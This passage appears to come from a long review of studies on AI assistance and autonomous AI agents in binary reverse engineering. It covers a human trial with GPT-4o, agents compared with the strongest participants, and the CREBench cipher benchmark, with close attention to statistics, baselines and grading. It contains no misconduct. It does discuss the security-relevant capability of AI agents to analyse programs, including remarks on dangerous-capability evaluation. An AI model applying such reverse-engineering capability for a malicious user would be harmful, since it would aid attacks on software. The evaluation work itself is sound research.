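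The same pattern appears in the real data. Doria and colleagues, who later tested AI agents on these binaries, took the ten people with the highest rates on each binary and scored them on the seven checkpoints alone. The RPC group averaged 6.7 points in 75.0 minutes, and the Secrets group averaged 5.5 points in 46.6 minutes. Dividing points by minutes gives 0.089 for RPC and 0.118 for Secrets, so the group with the lower score has the higher rate.

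Psychologists have used similar measures for years. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, simulated several of them, including one that divides the proportion of correct answers by response time. In the simulations, trading accuracy for speed generally shifted the measures. He recommends mixing the conditions at random through a long series of short tasks, so that a change of pace affects every condition equally. Participants in the reverse-engineering trial had just two long sessions, and could easily have worked at a different pace with AI than without it. One expert admitted being "prone to try to go faster and be less careful" with the model's help, and sometimes missing important details as a result. Everyone who completed both sessions received the $50 gift card, whether or not their solutions were right, so nobody lost money by stopping early.

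Short sessions pushed the averages up. Novices' average score divided by their average time is about 0.044 points a minute, but the average of their individual rates is about 0.06. That average can be higher only if shorter sessions tended to have higher rates, so a few novices who finished quickly could have had a large effect on the result.

### What novices gained

Novices averaged 0.07 points a minute with AI and 0.04 without it, which Basque and colleagues report as an improvement of 98.55% (p = 0.03). The rounded rates give 75%, but the researchers presumably calculated 98.55% from unrounded data. Rates that round to 0.07 and 0.04 are compatible with a rise of between 44% and 114%.

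Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06. Allowing for rounding, a rise from 0.06 to 0.07 is an increase of at most 36%, and possibly close to zero. The most likely explanation is again that the 0.06 covers all the novices' sessions. Rates of 0.037 without AI and 0.0735 with it would fit everything in the paper, because they round to 0.04 and 0.07, the second is about 98.6% higher, and their average rounds to 0.06. If so, "about double" is a fair summary, though the rounded rates cannot confirm the exact figure of 98.55%. Outsiders cannot check this because the researchers withhold individual results to protect participants' privacy.

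The doubling is also only an average over 24 people. The paper gives an effect size of 0.38, apparently measured as Cliff's delta. This means a randomly chosen novice session with AI would have a higher rate than one without AI about 69% of the time, which is a real advantage, though the rates with and without AI overlap a lot.

A doubled rate might mean that novices understood more, finished sooner, or both. The paper does not report novices' scores and times separately for sessions with and without AI. Both of these invented cases double the rate and roughly match the novices' overall averages of 3.1 points and 70 minutes.

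| Invented case | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| More understanding in the same time | 2.1 points in 70 minutes | 4.2 points in 70 minutes |
| The same understanding in less time | 3.1 points in 94 minutes | 3.1 points in 47 minutes |

This difference matters for a risk assessment. In the first case, AI lets novices work out things they would otherwise have missed, which is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift. In the second, novices reach the same partial understanding faster, which is throughput uplift. One novice reported that without the model they would not have understood the binary half as well in the same time. That supports the first case, but it is only one person's impression.

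Basque and colleagues also found no significant difference in rates between novices with AI and experts, and describe the novices as reaching expert levels. As Doria and colleagues point out, a test for differences cannot show that two groups are the same. With 24 people in each group, the test could easily miss a moderate gap. The claim is also about rates, so a novice who matches an expert's points per minute may still stop with a much less complete account of the program.

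The general pattern of less experienced people benefiting more also appears in other studies. In Yakdan and colleagues' malware study, students gained more from the better decompiler than professionals did. *ALT4Decompile* (2025), which presents a decompiler that uses a language model, reports a similar split among 12 people who judged its output. Those with only basic knowledge benefited most, and professionals gave lower ratings because they could already read the output of ordinary decompilers. These ratings reflect people's opinions of the code rather than what they achieved with it.

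### Why experts gained little

Experts' average rate was slightly higher with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. With samples of this size, a session with AI would have to beat one without it in about two out of three random pairings for the difference to reach significance. The study would therefore probably not have detected a 10% or 15% increase in experts' speed, which would still be useful to a company with many analysts.

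The recordings of individual functions may explain why the overall change was small. Experts with AI spent significantly less time on four functions, all of which implemented standard algorithms. The paper variously gives the improvement as 2.4 times, 238% and 248%. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the clearest reading is that these experts needed less than half the usual time. On two other functions, which contained custom code, experts with AI took at least three or four times as long, depending on how one reads "314% slower". They also returned to one of these two functions, which handled requests to the server, up to 14 times more often.

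Basque and colleagues say experts redistributed their effort, using the model for routine code and spending the time they saved on the unusual parts. But viewing times would look the same if the model's explanations of custom code had instead been confusing or wrong, and experts had needed longer to sort them out.

Experts made 728 requests to the AI and novices made 789, according to the EURECOM team's conference slides. The number of requests did not predict success. The ten AI users with the highest success rates averaged 29 requests and the ten with the lowest averaged 37, a difference that was not significant. The more successful group asked about half as many questions per function (1.71 against 3.43) and asked less often about long functions.

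They also tended to ask early. People who made all their requests about a function on their first visit to it averaged 0.13 points a minute, compared with 0.08 for all AI users. Basque and colleagues conclude that a model is most useful for a first impression. The evidence for that is weak, because participants chose when to ask. Someone who understands a function immediately has no reason to ask more questions later, and would score points quickly with or without the model.

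Forty-four of the 48 participants agreed that the AI helped them understand functions more quickly. They must have included at least 20 of the 24 experts, even though the experts' measured rates barely changed. EURECOM's own summary of the study compares this with a trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR, in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. The experts in the reverse-engineering trial did not slow down overall, but in both studies people spent time checking and correcting the AI's output.

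### Names and comments

AI is very productive at restoring the names, comments and types that compilation removes. Experts went from an average of 54 recovered items to 84 when they had the model, and novices from 41 to 67. (Those averages are increases of 56% and 63%, though the paper's abstract claims at least 66%.)

Participants who added more names and comments by hand tended to have higher understanding scores (p = 0.01), but the number the AI created had no significant relationship with the score (p = 0.34). Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function is part of understanding it, because the analyst has to decide what the function does. When the AI supplies the name, the analyst can skip that step. The causation could also run the other way, since people who understand a program find it easier to name its parts.

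Wrong names from the AI could also be part of the explanation. On 13 functions with standard algorithms, the AI's names were right 85% of the time and people's names 66%. The paper reports that difference as significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, possibly a misprint for 0.04. On the other 37 functions, which were custom code, the AI was right 57% of the time and people 65%, with no significant difference. An analyst who accepted every AI suggestion for the custom code would have had wrong names for about 43% of those functions.

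AI output seemed more useful when people acted on it. In the most common helpful sequence, which occurred 154 times, participants asked for a summary of a function and then renamed the function by hand. This sequence was associated with a higher understanding rate, which fits the idea that the analyst's own decision matters. However, this is again only a correlation, because participants chose how to work.

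*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of AI-generated names more directly, in a randomised experiment. The 40 participants, mostly students, each saw four functions of up to 50 lines from open-source software. For each function, participants were randomly assigned to see either plain Hex-Rays output or the same code with names and types from DIRTY, a specialised machine-learning model. They then answered two questions about what the code did.

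The names from DIRTY made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. They added an estimated 26 seconds to an answer, with a margin of error of about 33 seconds. The odds of a correct answer could plausibly have been anywhere from 40% lower to 45% higher. So the experiment rules out a dramatic improvement but not a modest one.

On one question, a plausible but misplaced name from DIRTY misled many participants. The function in the question took three inputs: a tree of data, a second function to run on each item in the tree, and some extra information. DIRTY gave the extra information the name that belonged to the second function. Almost everyone who saw the plain code matched the inputs correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got them wrong. The people who answered correctly had looked at how the code used each input, while the others had relied on the names. Across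 all the questions, participants who gave wrong answers also thought more highly of DIRTY's suggested types than those who answered correctly.

Developers of such tools usually test them without human participants, by measuring how closely the AI's names resemble those in the original source code. Many of these metrics compare spelling, so they treat `size` and `length` as completely different, although a reader would take them to mean almost the same thing. Yang and colleagues found that the standard metrics predicted comprehension poorly. One of them, Jaccard similarity, measures how many short sequences two names share, and higher scores on it were associated with slower answers and more mistakes. Higher scores on BERTScore, a metric designed to capture meaning, were associated with more correct answers but not faster ones.

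The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that developers cannot assume a tool with a high similarity score will help an analyst. It does not establish that better names confuse people, because it had only four functions and each metric could therefore take only four values. If the function with the most accurate names also happened to have the hardest questions, better names would seem to cause mistakes. Participants strongly preferred DIRTY's variable names to the decompiler's placeholders even though they performed no better with them, so user preference cannot replace a direct measure of comprehension.

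### Vulnerabilities that did not exist

Of the six AI features, the one for finding vulnerabilities had the worst results. Participants used it 34 times, and those who used it more tended to have lower understanding scores (correlation −0.35, p = 0.01). The feature may have given bad advice, or participants who were stuck may have been more likely to use it.

Three cases give more direct evidence of harm. When participants asked the model for vulnerabilities in RPC, three got answers describing a nonexistent buffer overflow (a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data), each in a different function. Each of the three spent more than three times as long as average on that function. All three included the overflow in their write-ups and, according to the EURECOM team's slides, submitted a wrong solution early.

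The slides report a hallucination rate below 1%, counting these three errors as the only statements the model made up in 1,517 responses. But the researchers found the errors by reading the write-ups, so they counted only false claims that participants believed and repeated. This left out at least one other false claim. An expert recalled the model reporting a use-after-free, a flaw where a program uses memory it has already released, and realising that the report was wrong. The true error rate must be higher than the slides suggest, and the 34 vulnerability requests would be a more informative denominator than all 1,517 responses.

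EURECOM's summary, by contrast, overstates how often the AI misled people, reporting false leads from the AI in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, about 20% of write-ups contained a misunderstanding of any kind, and half of those came from people working without AI. Only the three buffer overflows trace back to the model.

A false vulnerability report is slow to check with static tools alone. An analyst could normally run the program with an oversized input and see whether it crashes. Participants had no debugger and could not run anything, so they had to work it out from the code. They may therefore have lost more time than they would in ordinary work, although analysts cannot always run the software they examine.

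### The programs, tools and people in the trial

The study's participants used GPT-4o and other models from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Each of the six features in the right-click menu sent the model the decompiled text of one function, so the model received nothing else from the program unless the participant supplied it through the chat window. Agents can now move through a whole binary on their own, and in Doria and colleagues' later test the best of them did about as well on these two binaries as the strongest people had. The small gain for experts may therefore not hold for current tools.

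The binaries were small, with 26 functions each, compared with an average of about 1,200 in the Windows programs that Sava and colleagues collected. They contained none of the deliberate disguises that malware authors use. It is hard to predict how size would change the results, because a large program has more routine code, which the models handled well, but also more long functions and connections between functions, which the models handled badly. Thirty-one of the 48 participants agreed that the binaries represented real software, and five disagreed.

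Basque and colleagues recruited mostly through personal and professional contacts because they wanted people who had already used language models for reverse engineering. The volunteers came from universities and six security companies, and may have been more enthusiastic about AI than the average analyst. But past experience with AI did not predict better results. Frequent users made fewer requests than the others (20 per binary versus 35), and their understanding rates were no higher.

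The novices had two years' experience on average, and many of the students among the recruits had taken courses in subjects such as malware analysis. These novices knew what a decompiler was for and could judge some of the model's answers. The trial did not include anyone without training, who would have to learn those things first.

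## AI agents scored against the same human record

In October 2026 Doria and colleagues, including several researchers from the original trial, gave that trial's two binaries, RPC and Secrets, to nine language models working alone as agents. They scored the agents' write-ups on the same seven checkpoints used for the human participants. Three of the models scored about as well on both binaries as the ten best people did, and finished several times faster.

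Each agent worked in IDA Pro through an interface with 61 tools, which let it list functions, decompile them and look up which parts of the program call which. Like the human participants, it could read the program but not run it. The prompt described the task and suggested no strategy. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were closed commercial models. The other six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from Qwen 3.5 9B, which fits on a single graphics processor, to Kimi K3, which needs far more hardware. Every model attempted each binary five times, for 90 runs in total.

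### Testing whether an agent is nearly as good

As with the novices and experts in the original trial, a test that finds no significant difference between agents and people does not show that they perform equally well. Suppose an agent's five runs on RPC score 7, 7, 6, 4 and 2, an average of 5.2, while the top ten people average 6.7. The agent's average is 1.5 points lower, but its scores vary so much that the usual test finds no significant difference, with a p-value of about 0.2.

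Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains the same problem in medicine, where a trial's failure to find a difference could always be due to a lack of precision, however large the trial. Medical researchers used to commonly mistake such a result for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s, in which 59 claimed that two treatments were equivalent because a test had found no significant difference.

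A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the newcomer. The researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest shortfall that would be acceptable in practice, and the newcomer passes only if the data rule out anything larger. Doria and colleagues set the margin at one checkpoint. The calculation starts with the difference between the agent's average score and the people's. It then uses the spread of the scores to work out the largest shortfall that is still plausible. For Claude Opus 4.8 on RPC, the published averages and standard deviations give:

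```
difference      = 6.6 − 6.7 = −0.1
standard error  = √(0.5²/5 + 0.5²/10) ≈ 0.27
lower bound     = −0.1 − 1.86 × 0.27 ≈ −0.6
```

The 5 is the number of runs, the 10 is the number of people, and the multiplier 1.86 gives a one-sided 95% bound for samples of this size. Claude Opus 4.8 passes because its bound of −0.6 is above −1. The invented agent would fail, with a bound of about −3.6. Nine models on two binaries gave 18 tests, so Doria and colleagues adjusted the p-values to limit the share of false passes.

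They justify the margin by pointing out that even strong people sometimes missed a checkpoint. One point is also less than half the gap between the top ten people and the 28 in the middle, so an agent that passes is closer to the best people than to the typical ones. But the margin treats every checkpoint as equally important. An agent could miss the weakness in the encryption key, which is central to solving Secrets, and lose no more points than it would for not mentioning that the program manages files. The size of the margin also affects who passes, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 would have failed on RPC with a margin of half a point.

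### Three models pass

| People or model | RPC: average out of 7 | Secrets: average out of 7 | Passes on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 | |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 | |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 | No |
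| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 | No |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 | No |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 | No |

On Secrets, the three successful models each averaged more than the top ten people. Most of the other models did worse than the middle group of people on both binaries.

The study's primary test instead treated the three commercial models as a single group, which failed on RPC with an average of 5.2 and a lower bound of −2.2. It failed because of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three. The other two averaged 6.7, the same as the top ten people. The individual results are more useful, because somebody who wants a binary analysed will pick the best model available, not a random one from the same class. They also show that a model's class is a poor guide to its performance, since Kimi K3 is open-weight and Gemini 2.5 Pro is not.

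The statistics describe repeated runs on two programs. Doria and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output at each step, so five runs of one model are more like one analyst repeating a task than five analysts. GPT-5.5 Pro scored exactly 6 on Secrets in every run. That is good evidence of how it performs on Secrets, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how the model would perform on a third program.

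### Who the ten people were

The difficulty of the test depends on who is in the reference group. For each binary, Doria and colleagues ranked all 48 participants by understanding rate and took the top ten, so a slow, thorough person could score high and still be left out. They then compared the agents with those ten on score alone.

This probably made little difference. Given the published averages and spreads, only a few of the other 38 people could have scored high, and choosing the ten highest scores instead would have raised the human baseline by at most about 0.3 points. On RPC, the top ten took longer than the average participant (75 minutes against about 68), which is odd for a group chosen partly for speed.

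A more important problem is that some of the ten participants in the reference group probably had AI help. Basque and colleagues gave each participant AI on one binary and not the other, so about half the sessions on each binary were AI-assisted. Doria and colleagues describe the reference group as the ten strongest "unassisted" participants in their discussion of limitations, but their account of the ranking includes all 48 participants, and the three groups in their results (10, 28 and 10) add up to 48. Only about 24 people worked on each binary without AI, so a ranking of unassisted people could not have had 28 in the middle group. The reference group therefore almost certainly includes both assisted and unassisted participants. Doria and colleagues do not report how many of the ten had AI, and it could be more than half, since AI raised novices' rates.

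The mixture could have raised or lowered the bar for the agents. If AI helped people understand more, the bar was higher than unaided people would have set, and the agents' result is more impressive than it looks. If AI mainly led people to finish sooner, some would have entered the top ten on speed, with lower scores, and lowered the bar.

Choosing the best performers after seeing the results also raises the human baseline. Some of the ten will have been lucky as well as skilled, so the group would probably do a little worse on a new binary. The test does not adjust for this selection and treats the ten as an ordinary sample.

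The scoring probably favours the agents. The original trial gave an eighth point for fully correct solutions, partly to avoid penalising people who solved the problem without naming every algorithm. The new comparison drops that point, so a person who found the way into Secrets but wrote "a hash function" instead of "DJB2" loses a point with nothing to offset it, while an agent that lists every algorithm it recognises gets full credit. The scores also don't measure how often the agents' solutions would have worked.

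Even the weakest models outscored the bottom ten people on Secrets, 2.0 points to 0.7. The most likely explanation is that two of the points require only stating that the program manages files and can encrypt them, which some people may have thought too obvious to write down.

Axelsson warns that a non-inferiority result is only as meaningful as the standard behind it. Here the standard is the ten best of 48 volunteers, whom Doria and colleagues caution against treating as typical professionals. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* argues more broadly that developers often call models "super-human" based on human data too poorly collected or documented to support the comparison. The study by Doria and colleagues is better than most in that respect because it matched the tools, the task and the checkpoints. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard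 for chemical and biological evaluations, asks evaluators to report any important difference between the human and AI test conditions. By that standard, the study's main omission is the number of people in the human reference group who had AI assistance.

### Faster, at an unknown cost

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 75.0 minutes | 46.6 minutes |
| The three successful models | 10.5 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
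| Ratio | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Doria and colleagues calculated the ratios from times in seconds: 4,498 ÷ 628 for RPC and 2,797 ÷ 666 for Secrets. The agents took about the same time on both programs, so the ratios differ almost entirely because the human times differ. All 48 participants averaged 68 minutes on RPC and 70 minutes on Secrets, and the agents were a little over six times as fast as that average on each.

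These times stop when the agent finishes its write-up. An analyst would want to check the write-up before relying on it, and the study did not measure how long that takes. If checking took half an hour, the total would be 40.5 minutes on RPC, still well below 75. On Secrets, the total would be 41.1 minutes against 46.6, and the agent would lose most of its advantage.

The paper doesn't report the price per run or how much text the models generated, and it doesn't compare the models' fees with an analyst's wages. The commercial models made 26 tool calls per run on average, but that isn't enough to estimate a bill. The study therefore supports a claim about speed, but not about whether agents are cheaper.

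The study also does not measure uplift, because no group of people worked with the current agents. The only AI-assisted people in the record used the older models from the original trial. But a novice who handed in GPT-5.5 Pro's account of RPC unchanged would have scored close to full marks, far above the average novice in the trial, which suggests the potential uplift for novices is large. How much they would gain depends on whether they trusted the agent when it was right, which nobody tested. The highest-scoring people had almost no points left to gain on RPC, so the only benefit to them there would be saving time.

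### Marks from another model

The agents produced 630 write-ups, including those from the additional experiments described below. Doria and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge each write-up on seven checkpoints, giving a yes or no and a confidence score for each, which made 4,410 decisions in total. They tested GPT-5.1 on the 96 human write-ups that experts had already marked. Three people then independently checked 200 of its decisions on the agents' write-ups, in a sample that covered both binaries, commercial and open-weight models, and confident and unconfident answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with their consensus on 189 of the 200 decisions (94.5%).

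An error rate of 5.5% over seven checkpoints comes to about 0.4 wrong marks per write-up. Errors in both directions would mostly cancel out. If every error gave undeserved credit, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 would become borderline cases on RPC, but grading error could not plausibly explain the gap between the three best models and the rest. The two experts who marked the human write-ups agreed on 98% of points, so the automated grader is somewhat less consistent than a second expert would be.

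An OpenAI model might also mark another OpenAI model generously. The audit grouped models by class, not by developer, so it was not designed to detect this. Yes-or-no questions about specific facts leave less room for such bias than an overall mark would, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did as well as GPT-5.5 Pro.

Grading is harder when questions require more judgement. *Reveree* (2026), a benchmark that tracks how far reverse-engineering agents get through a task, uses a language model to decide whether an agent has understood certain key points. The model's verdicts matched those of an experienced reverse engineer in 53 of 60 cases (88.3%). In six of the seven disagreements, the model was too strict. An automated grader can therefore understate an agent's performance as well as overstate it, so each grader needs to be checked against human judgement.

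### Prior exposure and missing reasoning

The binaries and their source code were online before developers finished training some of the models, so Doria and colleagues treat contamination as an unresolved threat. They are somewhat reassured that the scoring rubric and the reference solutions were never released. But the original paper by Basque and colleagues explains in prose how to solve both programs and lists what earned each point, so a model trained on that paper would have had the answers and the marking scheme in its training data.

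The results do not settle whether contamination occurred. The three successful models opened most of the functions in each program, so they did not simply recite an answer, but memory could still have helped them interpret what they read. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the original paper and scored badly, which is consistent with contamination, but several newer models also scored badly. Later benchmarks such as SRE-Bench include controls against contamination.

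Doria and colleagues also ran the commercial models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it acts, so the scores may understate what those models can do. GPT-5.5 Pro had little room to improve on RPC, where it already averaged 6.8 out of 7, but Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained a lot. Extended reasoning would also have taken longer and reduced the models' speed advantage. The company that hosted the open-weight models may have served compressed versions of some of them, which can also lower performance.

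### Giving the model the whole program

Many of the weak scores reflect trouble with the tools. Seventeen runs scored zero, all but a few of them on RPC. In 12 of them, all by open-weight models, the agent made at most two useful tool calls and then wrote a complete account of a program it had barely looked at.

To find out how much the tools mattered, Doria and colleagues took them away and put the entire program's code into the prompt. They tried the output of four decompilers as well as plain disassembly. In a separate experiment, they kept the tools but had the decompile command return the original source code, with its real names and types. The table shows how average scores changed from the ordinary runs.

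| What the model received | Open-weight: RPC | Open-weight: Secrets | Commercial: RPC | Commercial: Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, one request at a time | +0.67 | +0.77 | +1.07 | +0.20 |
| Whole program, decompiled by IDA Pro | +2.73 | +1.37 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Whole program, disassembled | +0.43 | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.87 |

Seeing the whole decompiled program at once helped the open-weight models more than having perfect source code through the tools. They could evidently understand decompiled code, but were bad at deciding what to fetch and putting the pieces together. Giving them disassembly without the tools did not reliably help, so the code also had to be readable.

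With the whole program in the prompt, Gemma 4 31B, which runs on a single graphics processor, was the only model that both improved significantly and passed the non-inferiority test against the top ten people. It did so on RPC, where its average score rose from 3.2 to 6.8 with IDA Pro's decompiled code and to a perfect 7.0 with output from Ghidra, a free decompiler. No model did both on Secrets. An evaluator who tested Gemma only with the tools would have reported less than half the score it could reach on RPC. That is a serious error in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a malicious user can paste the code into the prompt.

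Source code and decompiled programs made no statistically significant difference to the commercial models as a group. They may still have had an effect, since there were only three models and an average gain of about one point on RPC is not trivial. GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 did significantly worse on Secrets when given the whole program decompiled by r2dec than when they used the tools.

In an earlier experiment, agents hardly needed a decompiler. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, gave agents 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from 2025 CTF competitions, with up to three attempts at each. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, solved 15 with a decompiler and 17 without one. OpenAI's Codex solved 14 either way. The logs show that the agents used the decompiler mainly to navigate the programs and worked out the important logic from the assembly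 code. On one puzzle, the decompiled code hid details that Claude Code needed, and it succeeded only when it had to read the assembly.

The two studies are compatible. Nishizaka and colleagues tested strong agents that could also run the program, use a debugger and write their own scripts, and many of the puzzles contained disguises that confuse decompilers. In the newer study, the models that gained most from decompiled code were weak ones that could only read. The value of a tool therefore depends on the model and on what else it can use, so each score applies to a model with a particular set of tools.

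Nishizaka and colleagues also compared their agents with people, using the share of competing teams that had solved each puzzle. The agents were more likely to solve puzzles that more teams had solved. One exception was a disguised pipe puzzle, which every agent solved although only 2.1% of teams had. This human baseline has the same flaw as the top-ten reference, because many competitions let teams use AI agents and nobody knows how many teams did.

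### How agents move through a program

The human trial recorded every move between functions in IDA Pro, so Doria and colleagues could compare how the three successful models and the top ten people on each binary explored the same code. They define a jump as a move between functions at different levels of the program when neither calls the other. The figures are medians.

| | RPC: agents | RPC: people | Secrets: agents | Secrets: people |
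|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that were jumps | 82% | 7% | 74% | 31% |
| Views of a function already seen | 8% | 86% | 6% | 77% |
| Share of functions opened | 96% | 93% | 88% | 94% |

People followed the program's structure from one function to the next and kept returning to functions they had already read. The agents fetched functions from all over the program and mostly read each one once, but covered about as much of the program as people did. Doria and colleagues call the agents' approach "greedy fetching". The published significance levels are the lowest the test can produce, which happens only if all three models jumped more and returned less than every one of the ten people.

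Part of the contrast comes from how people and agents view the code. A person sees roughly one function at a time and has to reopen it to check a detail, while everything an agent has fetched stays in its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. This may also explain why the best agents never renamed a function or left a comment, though they had tools for both. In the human trial, people who named more things by hand tended to understand more, but the agents reached the same scores without any such notes.

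When the decompile command returned original source code instead of decompiled code, the three models opened fewer functions, down from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets, and understood the programs just as well. They seem to open more functions when working with decompiled code because it is hard to interpret in isolation.

Greedy fetching works on a program with 26 functions because all the code fits in the model's context window. To see how often this would hold for other programs, Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs from Windows and Linux and compared the size of the output with the models' context windows. The output from 2% of Linux system programs and 39% of Windows applications was too large even for models that can hold a million tokens (word fragments) or more. For the models that run on a single graphics processor, the output from 67% of Windows applications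 was too large, so Gemma 4 could not repeat on most of them what it did with RPC. An agent working on one of these oversized programs would have to choose what to read and keep some record of what it had learned, neither of which the successful agents on RPC and Secrets needed to do.

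## A three-expert baseline for cryptographic binaries

Six months before Doria and colleagues found the best agents level with strong human analysts, CREBench found people well ahead. The benchmark, released in April 2026, tests whether AI agents can reverse-engineer programs that encrypt data. Three human experts attempted some of the challenges and averaged 92.19 points out of 100, while the best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, averaged about 64. CREBench concludes that people still have a clear advantage in highly specialised reverse engineering, but calls that position "precarious".

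Those two averages come from different sets of challenges. On the challenges that the experts and GPT-5.4 both attempted, the gap was about 45 points instead of 28.

### What the challenges ask

Each CREBench program works like a serial-number check. It takes an input, encrypts it with a key stored somewhere in the program, and compares the result with a stored target. The solver has to work out which input the program accepts.

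The developers combined 48 published ciphers, three insecure ways of storing the key and three difficulty levels to make 432 challenges. At the easiest level, the compiler does not optimise the code, so the decompiled program keeps a fairly clear structure. At the middle level, full optimisation merges functions and makes the code much harder to follow. The hardest level also scrambles the fixed tables of numbers that many ciphers use, which analysts and scanning tools could otherwise recognise immediately. The program restores these tables only when it runs.

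Each challenge has four sub-tasks worth 25 points each.

| Sub-task | Full marks for | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Name the algorithm | The cipher's name or an accepted alias | 15 points for an incomplete answer from the right family |
| Recover the key | The key and, in half the challenges, a second starting value | 12 points for one of the two values |
| Rewrite the program in Python | Correct output on five hidden test inputs | 5 points for each correct output |
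| Recover the hidden input | The input the program accepts | None |

A program can check all four answers, so nobody has to judge a written explanation. But the check on the key is strict. Some models recovered the hidden input but lost points for the key because they submitted its bytes in the wrong order or confused it with the starting value.

The models did best on the first two sub-tasks and much worse on the last two. The experts, by contrast, recovered the keys almost perfectly but struggled to name the algorithm, because of the disguise and because little public information exists about some of the ciphers.

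The models often settled on a famous cipher too early. GPT-5.2 wrongly answered AES, the most widely used modern cipher, 181 times. The developers reviewed six of the models' runs with human experts, who noticed that people usually keep several candidates open and look for a detail that distinguishes them. People were also more willing to leave a blocked sub-task and try another route to the hidden input. The models quickly wrote scripts and ran heavy automated analyses that a person with limited time would rarely attempt. An expert working with a model might therefore do better than either alone, but CREBench did not test that combination, so it does not measure uplift.

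### The same 48 challenges

GPT-5.4's score of 64 points is an average over all 432 challenges, but the experts attempted only 48, one for each cipher, all at the hardest level. The developers' appendix gives the model's score on the same 48.

| Solver | Challenges | Average score | Hidden inputs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, headline result | 432 | 64.0 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, experts' challenges | 48 | 47.6 | 19 of 48 |
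| Three experts | 48 | 92.2 | 43 of 48 |

The matched gap is 92.19 − 47.60 = 44.59 points, more than 1.5 times the headline gap of 28.15. GPT-5.4 earned about half the available points on the first three sub-tasks, so it often made real progress without reaching the end.

The matched figure covers only the combination of disguise and key storage that the developers say was hardest for GPT-5.4. The experts could have done only slightly better on easier programs. If they had scored at least as well on the other 384 challenges, their average over the full benchmark would have been between 92 and 99, and the overall gap between 28 and 35 points. The headline comparison therefore probably understates the human lead on the whole benchmark, but not by much.

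### Attempts and limits

The model's headline score takes the best of three attempts at each challenge, while the experts had one attempt. This favours the model, so a single-attempt comparison would normally widen the gap. How much wider is unclear, because the paper is inconsistent about how many attempts the 47.60 reflects. The appendix describes it as the best of three, but the main text reports the same number in a comparison of agent software, where it states that the developers used single attempts to save money. With one attempt each, the gap is 44.59 points if the main text is right and larger if the appendix is right.

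Counting attempts is also a rough way to compare people with models. An expert had two hours and could abandon a bad idea and start again in that time. A model's attempt ended after 30 steps or 600,000 tokens. It had three attempts but could not carry over what it had learned from one to the next.

One of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs shows how a step limit can affect a score. The model suspected at its seventh step that a program used the Blowfish cipher, and later confirmed this by finding Blowfish's standard tables in memory. It then spent its remaining steps in the debugger and never submitted an answer, so it scored zero out of 100. Submitting the cipher's name alone would have earned 25 points.

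The developers doubled the limits for three models on ten challenges to check whether the limits had lowered their scores. Average scores rose by less than two points, which suggests the limits had little effect on those three models. However, the test did not include GPT-5.4, and ten challenges are too few to rule out a larger effect on the hardest programs.

The software around the model mattered more. The developers built a simple framework so that every model would work under the same conditions. When they ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, its score on the 48 hard challenges rose from 47.60 to 62.69, and it recovered 25 hidden inputs instead of 19. Codex made it easier for the model to run its reconstruction of a program, compare the output with the original and fix small errors. The 15-point gain is a third of the matched gap between GPT-5.4 and the experts, and it reduces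 the experts' lead to 29.5 points, which happens to be close to the headline figure. The developers, however, say the difference between Codex and their framework is not large and that the framework does not limit the model.

Other conditions were better matched. Both sides had standard analysis tools and web search, which let the experts read descriptions of ciphers and the source code of cryptographic libraries. The experts could not use language models, so their results provide a baseline without AI assistance. The top-ten group in Doria and colleagues' study almost certainly included people who had such assistance.

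### What three people can represent

One of the three experts had more than 20 years' experience, and another had seven years in reverse engineering. The experts recovered 43 of the 48 hidden inputs within the time limit, so GPT-5.4's low score cannot be due mainly to broken or impossible challenges. The two conventional automated tools that the developers tried, angr and S2E, could not show that the challenges were solvable, because both timed out after an hour on every case.

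Scores from a panel of three are much weaker evidence about experts in general than about the panel itself. Suppose its members had scored 84, 93 and 100. Their average would be 92, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the average of all similar experts would start at about 72. Even that calculation assumes that the three were a random sample of experts, and evaluators usually recruit people they know to be good. Using 48 challenges makes the estimate of this panel's performance on such programs more precise, but adds no information about how a fourth expert would score.

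CREBench also reports a single score for all three experts. If they divided the challenges, the score is an average of individual performances, though each person may have taken the ciphers they knew best. If they worked together, it is a team score, and any one of them might have done worse alone. A company deciding whether an agent could replace one analyst needs an individual baseline, while a company with a team of specialists may care more about team performance.

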